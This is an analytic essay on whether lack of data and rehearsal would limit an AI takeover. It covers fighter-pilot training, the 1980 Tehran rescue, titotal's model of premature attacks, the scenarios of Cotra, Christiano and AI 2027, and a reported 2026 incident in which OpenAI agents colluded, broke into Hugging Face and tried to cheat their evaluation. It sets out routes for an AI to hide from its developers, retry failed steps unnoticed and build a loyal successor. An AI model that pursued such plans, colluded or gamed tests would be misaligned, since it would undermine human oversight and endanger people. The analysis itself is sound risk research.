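Studies suggest that much of people's skill is tied to where they work and whom they work with. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano reported in 2006 that heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals got better results at a hospital when they had recently operated there more often. Extra operations at other hospitals made no clear difference. Boris Groysberg and colleagues found that star financial analysts usually did worse for years after changing firms, but that those who moved with colleagues did better. An AI system has an advantage here because it can bring copies of itself as colleagues. But it can't bring the nurses and other staff a surgeon works with, and part of a surgeon's skill seems to lie in knowing them.

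A system deployed in many places would also observe rare events often. If a company has a boardroom revolt once in 50 years, a director might see one in a career. A system that worked in 10,000 such companies would see about 200 a year, and could compare the revolts that succeeded with those that failed. These records would be the closest thing to a large dataset on power struggles that anyone is likely to collect, although they wouldn't cover struggles in which the losing side has an army.

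The developer would first need permission to combine what the copies had seen. Business customers commonly have contracts that stop AI companies from training on their data, and a bank doesn't want its secrets to improve a rival's assistant. These legal and trust barriers could weaken if the combined system were useful enough. Each copy can also learn about its own workplace without pooling, by keeping notes.

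If Reed is right that most of the missing data will come only from deployment, the shortage therefore offers less protection each time another institution adopts AI. The shortage of data for running an unfamiliar company could largely disappear once AI systems had worked in enough companies and had spent some time in that one. Seizing power depends much more on local knowledge, so it matters most whether a system works inside the ministries and armed forces concerned. A government can still decide what such a system may read, how long it may remember what it reads, and whether its copies may share that information.

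Even full access to an institution's internal messages would provide little data on rare decisions. Years of messages from a defence ministry would show whose requests people answer first, who covers for whom and which rules everyone ignores, but they would contain very few cases of an officer deciding whether to obey an illegal order.

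## Seizing power without a rehearsal

An AI system could read a defence ministry's messages for years, learn whom every officer trusts, and still have no experience of taking the ministry over. It couldn't practise openly, because people would shut it down once they understood what it was practising. A failed attempt would also alert them, so the AI couldn't test the whole plan before relying on it.

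A rehearsal is practice of a whole operation under realistic conditions. If rehearsals help people a lot, the lack of one is a good reason to expect an AI takeover to fail. It can't be a decisive reason, because coup plotters can't rehearse openly either and about half of coups succeed, though plotters usually have troops from the start.

### What practice was worth to fighter pilots

Air combat provides the best-known figures on the value of practice. Studies of the Vietnam War found that an American pilot's life expectancy rose sharply after ten combat missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Aggressors*. In 1975 a group of Air Force officers therefore proposed Red Flag, a mock war over the Nevada desert against pilots who imitated the enemy. It was meant to give crews the experience of those first ten missions before they entered real combat, according to Nellis Air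 Force Base's *40 years of Red Flag at Nellis*.

Older data show that a pilot's risk of dying could fall quickly with experience. *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikam and Frick, 1970) reviewed figures on French, American and German pilots in "decisive" combats of the two world wars, in which a pilot either died or shot down an opponent. The chance of dying was roughly 40 per cent in a pilot's first decisive combat and about 2 per cent after ten.

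H. Weiss, the researcher who compiled the figures, thought the weakest pilots had died first. Learning is the more obvious explanation, but Weiss doubted that anyone could improve twentyfold in so few fights. To see how the early deaths of weak pilots could produce these figures, suppose half of all new pilots have a 75 per cent chance of dying in each decisive combat, the other half have a 2 per cent chance, and nobody improves.

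| Decisive combat | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of remaining pilots who die in it | 38.5% | 16.8% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Even without any learning, the death rate falls almost as far as it did in the real data. Millikam and Frick suspected that pilots learned and that weak pilots died early, but they called the evidence inconclusive and suggested that only controlled experiments might separate the two effects. The difference matters for AI because a newcomer needs practice if pilots survived by learning. But if the weak pilots died first, some pilots were already excellent in their first fight, and a talented AI system might be too.

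According to *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020), US Navy pilots shot down nine North Vietnamese fighters and lost six aircraft in the 13 months before American bombing stopped in 1968. The Navy then set up the Top Gun school, where crews practised against aircraft that resembled the enemy's. When the air war resumed in 1972, Navy fighters shot down 24 aircraft and lost two, a ratio of 12 to 1. The Air Force, which had not made a similar change to its training in time, shot down 48 and lost 24, a ratio of 2 to 1.

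Angevine thinks training was the main reason, partly because returning Navy pilots said the enemy fought like their Top Gun instructors, only less well. But the Navy also had better missiles, and it sent experienced pilots back into combat while the Air Force kept replacing its experienced pilots with beginners. William Sayers, a former American military analyst, argues on HistoryNet that the difference came mostly from geography and radar. Navy aircraft approached from the sea, with ships watching for enemy fighters. Air Force crews flew in over land with little radar cover, and the enemy often attacked them from behind. In 81 per cent of American losses, the crew noticed the attack too late or not at all. After the Air Force opened a warning centre in August 1972, its patrols against enemy fighters shot down 15 aircraft and lost one.

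The numbers are also small. Two more losses would have cut the Navy's ratio to 6 to 1. The 13 months before Top Gun were unusually bad, too. If we count all the Navy's earlier fights, using Sayers's totals for the war, its ratio before Top Gun was about 3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. Practice probably helped, but these figures can't show how much. Sayers's explanation is more worrying for AI, because a plotter can gather information about an opponent's position without rehearsing.

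### Two raids

In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue the hostages held at the US embassy in Tehran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) describes what went wrong. Eight helicopters set out on a flight of about 600 nautical miles to a landing site in the Iranian desert, and the plan needed at least six to continue. Dust clouds and mechanical trouble left only five. The commander called off the mission, and during the withdrawal a helicopter hit a refuelling plane, killing eight men.

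The force had prepared for more than five months and practised every segment of the plan. But the units trained far apart, and the whole force never rehearsed the final plan together, largely to keep it secret. The officers who reviewed the mission thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed weaknesses in command. One pilot turned back when he was minutes from flying out of the dust. The helicopters were keeping radio silence, so nobody had told him the weather was clear at the landing site, and he later said he would have continued if he had known.

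The reviewers also thought the force needed more helicopters. If each had a 70 per cent chance of arriving fit to continue, independently of the others, at least six out of eight would do so 55 per cent of the time, and at least six out of ten 85 per cent of the time. Spare capacity can therefore make up for some missing practice, and an AI system could easily run spare copies of itself. Spares help less when one problem affects all of them at once, as the dust did, and a larger force is harder to hide.

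The American commandos who killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011 had rehearsed on full-sized models of his compound. One of their helicopters still crash-landed, reportedly in part because the compound's solid walls disturbed the air in a way that the model's wire fence had not. The team finished the raid and left with the help of a back-up helicopter. The rehearsal failed to reveal the most serious problem, though it may have helped the team cope with it.

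These two raids don't show that rehearsal decides who succeeds. They were 31 years apart, with different equipment and very different targets, and people compare them because one failed and the other succeeded. The 1980 reviewers said that no single change, nor all their suggested changes together, could have guaranteed success. They had stronger evidence about the effects of secrecy, which deprived the rescuers of practice, outside criticism of the plan and even a written copy of it. An AI system hiding from its own developer would face the same choice between practising and staying hidden.

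### Systems that attack too early

titotal, the physicist who disputed the story of the falling apple, thinks that some AI systems would get this choice wrong and attack before they were ready. titotal calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft, who charges into battle while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. If many AI systems secretly want to take over, each has to guess when it is ready. The first to attack will probably be one that badly overestimates itself, and its failure will alert people to the others.

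In titotal's simplest model, each of a thousand systems needs ten years to prepare. Their estimates of this time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so most are fairly accurate. Yet the first attack typically comes after about four years. This result depends heavily on how many systems make independent estimates, as the table shows.

| Independent systems | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
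| Chance that at least one attacks over two years too early | 16% | 40% | 82% | Almost 100% |

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies provide something closer to one independent estimate than to a thousand. titotal counts each new version of a model as a separate system, which increases the number of estimates. But in titotal's simulations, the first attack can come from a system that is ready, when new versions improve quickly and the early ones don't underestimate the task too badly.

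A cautious system could also wait until it was almost certain to win. titotal replies that waiting is risky, because the developer may replace the system or a rival with different aims may act first, so some systems might gamble on a small chance of success. This is plausible, but even if some systems are reckless, a patient one could still be waiting after they had failed.

Catching a failed attempt could even make the next one more dangerous. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, considers how a company might respond after stopping its model from seizing control. The easiest response is to penalise the behaviour in training, but Cotra expects this would teach the model to be more patient and calculating. The failed attempt would then serve as a rehearsal, because the penalty would give the model feedback on it.

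A warning also helps only if people act on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any disaster people survive will come from a much weaker AI than the one to fear, so they may draw the wrong lesson. After a terrorist attack planned with AI, for example, companies might say they needed to quickly build better AI for defence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions a warning must meet, such as coming early enough for people to react, and concludes that quite possibly no warning will produce an adequate response.

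People have dismissed early signs before. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and hack him. Fortune (2026) reported that most people weren't very worried, because they knew the chatbot couldn't actually do it. Fortune also wrote in March 2026 that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, had no obligation to report such incidents.

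### The Hugging Face break-in

A more serious warning came four months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

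The incident partly fits titotal's prediction, since flawed systems acted rashly and people found out. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators found that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". But cheating on a test is very different from trying to take over, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra points out that they could easily have been more secretive, and says this might be the last clear warning.

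Cotra also says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months before to a full AI takeover. The estimate is worth taking seriously as the reaction of someone who read the agents' messages, but nobody has seen a full takeover or has a scale for measuring how close one is.

Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, notes that agents had already been using unapproved message boards in training since May. Whatever OpenAI knew about this at the time, it didn't prevent the July attack. The attack drew a much stronger reaction than Bing's threats had. OpenAI published its own technical report and let outsiders investigate, although their agreement excluded the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In November, California sued the company over its safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent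 similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

### Practising the parts at work

The main reply to the rehearsal problem is that companies will give AI systems most of the necessary practice. They want AI that can plan, negotiate, manage people, defend computer networks and run large organisations, and all of these skills would be useful in a takeover. The skills of general AI models also tend to improve together, and copies of a model can divide the work. Both points weaken the objection that one system would have to be close to the best at everything, as hardly any person is.

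Cotra's earlier essay turns this reply into a detailed scenario. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a huge range of difficult tasks, and people rate the results. Alex learns to make creative plans for long-term goals, including in new situations. While people remain in charge, it earns the highest ratings by appearing safe. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research, and people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Eventually, seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to get almost anything it might want. Cotra thinks takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead with only the most obvious precautions and this kind of training keeps working.

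The scenario can't settle the dispute about missing data, because it depends on the assumption that broad training produces a planner able to handle new problems, which is what a sceptic doubts. The rapid progress on unfamiliar games in autumn 2026 is better evidence for Cotra's assumption, though mistakes in those games were quick and harmless.

The Iran mission shows that people can practise every part of a plan and still fail when they combine the parts. AI agents might find combining them easier. Copies of one model share habits and can exchange messages almost instantly, whereas the rescue force had to combine units from several military services. The OpenAI agents organised themselves on a large scale without anyone assigning them to teams. However, if agents had been using message boards in training since May, some of that skill may have come from practice.

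Governments also plan and practise some parts of a seizure of power for other reasons. The Greek colonels who took over in 1967 used Prometheus, a plan the army had prepared for a communist uprising. An AI system that helped to organise military exercises could learn, without arousing suspicion, how troops take control of a city.

Ordinary work gives much less practice at dealing with resistance. Employees follow an AI manager's instructions because the owners have told them to, and a bank lets an AI system move money because its staff can reverse a mistake. If the same system gave the same instructions against the owners' wishes, people might refuse, call the police or cut its power, and it would have learned little from years of successful management about which to expect. Similarly, an army exercise doesn't show whether soldiers would obey a real order to occupy the television station,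 because every soldier knows it is only an exercise.

### Gradual loss of control

An AI system wouldn't need to overcome such resistance if people gave up control little by little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this possibility in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In his scenario, AI systems become extremely good at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, and institutions that rely on them do better than those that don't. But the measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. For instance, reported crime might fall because victims have stopped going to the police. By the time people recognise the problem, they no longer understand the systems well enough to correct them.

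The lack of a rehearsal is hardly an obstacle here. Each step is ordinary work with plenty of data, and if one goes wrong, people treat it as a fault and fix it. Suppose that every year, institutions hand over to AI a tenth of the decisions they still make. After ten years they would be making only about 35 per cent of the original decisions, although no single year looked like a takeover. If people agreed to every step and no AI system was seeking power, this might not count as a takeover, but it could be just as hard to reverse.

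Christiano's essay also describes systems that do seek influence and behave well for as long as that serves them. In a crisis such as a war, many of them might stop cooperating at once, when people depended on them too much to recover. In Cotra's similar account of what could follow the Hugging Face incident, a group of agents secretly establishes itself inside an AI company, then brings in newer and more capable models. The agents use force only after the company has handed over more of its work to them and governments and armies have come to depend on them too.

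Both accounts still include a confrontation that nobody has rehearsed. But it comes when people have lost most of their means of resisting, so the AI systems would need much less skill to win. The gradual route has a different weakness, because it depends on people handing over control for years. During that time, any company or government could look more closely at what its systems were doing and take back some of the work. We can see the early steps in ordinary business, but the later ones are still speculation.

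### Defenders without practice

The people trying to stop an AI takeover would also be doing it for the first time. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working on what to do after a serious warning. This weakens the argument from missing data, because inexperience is a disadvantage to an attacker only if the defenders have more experience.

The Iran mission also shows how preparing only after a crisis begins can delay a response. When the crisis began in November 1979, the planners didn't use an existing organisation for such missions. They had to find staff, choose units and train them first, and the reviewers concluded that the mission had no realistic chance of success until the end of March. The reviewers recommended a permanent task force so that the next group wouldn't have to start from nothing.

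Defenders have one clear advantage, since they can practise openly. An AI company could rehearse shutting down every copy of a model. A ministry could work for a day without its AI systems to find out which jobs its staff could no longer do. Such drills would also speed up the response to a suspected attack. But an AI system that handles the ministry's messages could read the plans for the drill and learn from the results. To prevent this, the defenders would have to hide some of their preparations from it, and might then have to give up some practice, as the rescuers did in 1980.

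## A takeover scenario assessed step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes, almost month by month, how AI systems could take over. Because the scenario consists of specific events, we can ask whether a shortage of data would have prevented each one.

The story has two endings, and this section assesses the worse one. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and by 2027 a model called Agent-4 does nearly all of it. Agent-4's aims differ from its makers'. Researchers notice warning signs, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government and spreads through the economy and the armed forces. It makes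 a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and their joint successor runs a vast robot economy before killing almost everyone in 2030.

Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, interviewed Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, about how literally to take it. Lifland said they chose what seemed most likely for the main points, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. He recalled giving their guess about the AI's goals perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Always choosing the most likely event would also have been a mistake. A very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month has a 67 per cent chance of happening at least once in three years, yet a story written that way would never include it. The low probability of this exact story is therefore weak evidence about the risk of takeover, and it makes more sense to assess the broad steps.

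### Where the data run out

The table divides the scenario into eight steps and applies the earlier questions about data to each. It assumes that the AI system wants to take over, so the ratings concern only its ability.

| Step | Data available | What might fill the gap | Would scarcity bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Automate AI research | Plenty on coding and small experiments, little on choosing problems | Experiments | It would slow the work |
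| 2. Survive suspicion inside the company | Few past cases, and discovery is costly | Feedback during training | Yes, unless people let the matter drop |
| 3. Build a loyal successor | Plenty from small tests, none on loyalty once the successor has power | Experiments | Possibly |
| 4. Win the trust of company and government | Few public records, many private messages | Deployment | Probably not |
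| 5. Spread through the economy and armed forces | Plenty on ordinary work, little on war | Deployment and simulators | Not for ordinary work |
| 6. Bargain with a rival AI | No past cases at this level | Self-play and transfer from human bargaining | Possibly |
| 7. Run a robot economy | Much on manufacturing, little on new designs | Experiments and human workers | It would cause delay |
| 8. Remove people's remaining power | No past cases and no rehearsal | Overwhelming strength | Only if the AI tries too early |

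The first step affects all the others because in the story it solves much of the data problem. Judgement about which research to pursue is hard to train at first, since feedback is slow and examples are few. OpenBrain responds by giving teams of AI copies open-ended research problems and scoring the results. By September 2027 the automated researchers have also made AI learn much more efficiently, though it still needs about 4,000 times as much computing as a human brain. If that happened in reality, Patel's objection would be much weaker at every later step, but Reed's would remain.

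Agent-4 fails at the second step. Adding random noise to it improves its work on some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging that work, and tools for reading its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception. The committee lets Agent-4 continue because its members are afraid of losing to China. If two members had voted the other way, the story would presumably have followed its other ending, in which the company slows down and people stay in control. Agent-4's lack of practice at deceiving its makers would therefore have stopped it if people had acted on what they found. A real system might get some practice, though. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that penalising a system for lying may teach it which lies people can detect.

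At the third step, Agent-4 faces the same problem as human safety researchers and begins with no better methods for shaping an AI's aims. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and they can learn a lot from quick experiments on tiny networks. But Agent-4 can't safely test whether a successor will stay loyal after becoming more powerful than Agent-4. Anyone who thinks people couldn't solve this problem in time needs a reason to think Agent-4 could, and speed is a good reason only for the part that small experiments can settle.

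Agent-5 could win trust without exceptional political skill. *AI 2027* notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 can also read the company's internal messages, and officials talk to it for hours every day, so it gets far more feedback than an outsider would.

The last step requires little skill in the story, although it looks the hardest because nobody has ever done it. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off. It prefers to gain power gradually. The AIs are "not in a rush", as Lifland told Filan. The attack comes in 2030, when AI runs the factories and the weapons and almost nobody can resist, as in Christiano's account of a gradual loss of control.

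### Multiplying the steps

A common way to turn such a list into a forecast is to give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities together. As an illustration, if each of eight independent steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 43 per cent. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, and so is still more likely than not to succeed, the chance that all eight do is only 6 per cent.

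If the system can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, its chance of success at each step rises from 70 per cent to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²), and its chance of completing all eight steps rises from about 6 per cent to 47 per cent.

Unnoticed retries are more plausible at some steps than at others. A failed experiment, an unconvincing briefing, a poor product or a badly designed factory would look like an ordinary mistake, so steps 1, 4, 5 and 7 probably allow a second attempt. But an AI system caught deceiving its makers may not get a second chance.

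| Chance of success per step | No retries | One retry at steps 1, 4, 5 and 7 | One retry at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 43% | 63% | 92% |
| 70% | 6% | 16% | 47% |

All these figures depend on the assumption that the steps are independent, which can be a serious mistake. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly. At her murder trial, an expert witness squared the 1 in 8,543 chance of one such death to get 1 in 73 million. But the children shared genes and a home, so whatever caused the first death might have made the second more likely. Clark spent more than three years in prison before judges overturned her conviction.

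Success at each step of a takeover also depends on how well the AI system learns unfamiliar things. Suppose the system is equally likely to be a good learner, with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, or a bad one, with a 45 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 70 per cent, but the chance of succeeding at all eight is about 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if the steps were independent. The chance is higher because a system that succeeds at the early steps is probably a good learner, which makes it more likely to succeed at the later ones.

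Dependence between steps can also lower the result, if success at one step puts people on guard at the next. In the story, news of Agent-4 leads to subpoenas from Congress and a new oversight committee. Carlsmith expects that serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. In this scenario, dependence seems more likely to raise the result than lower it, because one family of models has to carry out every step and the same institutions repeatedly decide whether to trust it. An early failure could reverse that balance if it were public and frightening enough.

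### Two readers of the same table

The next table gives two sets of invented inputs, one for a sceptic and one for a worried reader. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column shows the worried reader's figure divided by the sceptic's.

| Step | Sceptic | Worried reader | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Automate AI research | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
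| 2. Survive suspicion | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 3. Build a loyal successor | 20% | 80% | 4.0 |
| 4. Win trust | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 5. Spread through economy and armed forces | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 6. Bargain with a rival AI | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 7. Run a robot economy | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 8. Remove people's remaining power | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All eight | 0.35% | 31% | 90 |

The worried reader's answer is 90 times the sceptic's, and most of the difference comes from steps 3, 6 and 8. If the sceptic adopted the worried reader's figures for steps 3 and 8, the total would rise from 0.35 to 6.6 per cent, and adding step 6 would take it to 10.5 per cent. If the sceptic adopted the other five figures instead, the total would rise only to 1 per cent. So even if the two agreed on whether AI can automate research or run factories, their answers would still be far apart.

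They disagree about step 3, the loyal successor, because they differ over whether experiments can replace a test that nobody can safely run. They disagree about step 8 for a different reason. The sceptic is imagining an AI system with no experience of resistance confronting armies and police forces. But by step 8 the first seven steps have succeeded, and AI controls most of the weapons, so the sceptic should give this step a much higher probability. If it were 90 per cent, the total would be 1.6 per cent, which is still low but more than four times as high as before.

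### Criticism of the method

This is one of three errors that Yudkowsky describes in a 2016 post on what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded, or they can't imagine how much that success would change their minds. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

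Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74 per cent. Trump won the nomination, but one such result can't show that the method usually fails, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen.

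Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his figures did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he knew of no other route with a serious chance of working. He added that businesses use the method successfully to estimate how many people who see an offer will buy something, and he asked for more examples before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is fair, but takeover forecasts can't be checked the way a business checks its estimates against thousands of customers.

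Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5 per cent that three premises all hold: powerful AI agents become possible by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and the unsafe ones disempower humanity. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a combined 77 per cent, and thought even that was a little low.

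Soares suggested that anyone who lists the steps to catastrophe should also list the steps to survival. If people must do six things right to stay in control, with a 70 per cent chance of each, multiplying gives them a 12 per cent chance of survival. The same method now puts the chance of disaster at 88 per cent. Carlsmith found the idea helpful but replied that people might survive without getting everything on such a list right. Any list, including one of the steps to a takeover, has to be checked for whether every step is necessary. An AI doesn't need to bargain with a rival AI, for instance, if it has no close rival.

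The final percentage is therefore a poor estimate of the risk. The method is more useful for finding which steps two people disagree about, provided they agree on what each step assumes.

### Common mistakes

Several other mistakes are easy to make in an assessment like this one:

- Treating a new act as one without data. Nobody has run an economy of robots, but engineers have long experience of building factories, and most of that knowledge would carry over.
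- Counting only one route. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, describes a different path, in which an AI system secretly gains control of its creators' computers. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) reworks the story of OpenBrain with several companies close together instead of one far ahead. Three independent routes with a 6 per cent chance each would give a 17 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.
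- Assuming no retries. The opposite mistake is to count a thousand identical copies as a thousand independent attempts.
- Assuming that defenders do nothing new. Carlsmith expects future defenders to have much better tools, including AI systems they can trust. But in *AI 2027* the defenders' AI is part of the problem, because the older models that monitor Agent-5 either can't follow its work or are on its side.
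- Using last year's benchmark scores. The story's model of early 2026 is bad at video games it hasn't played before. That was true of real models in March 2026, but not by September. It is just as risky to assume that everything will arrive on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the story's own authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become about 49. Yet FutureSearch (2026), a group of forecasters who had considered the story far-fetched, found a year later that many of its specific predictions were close to reality.
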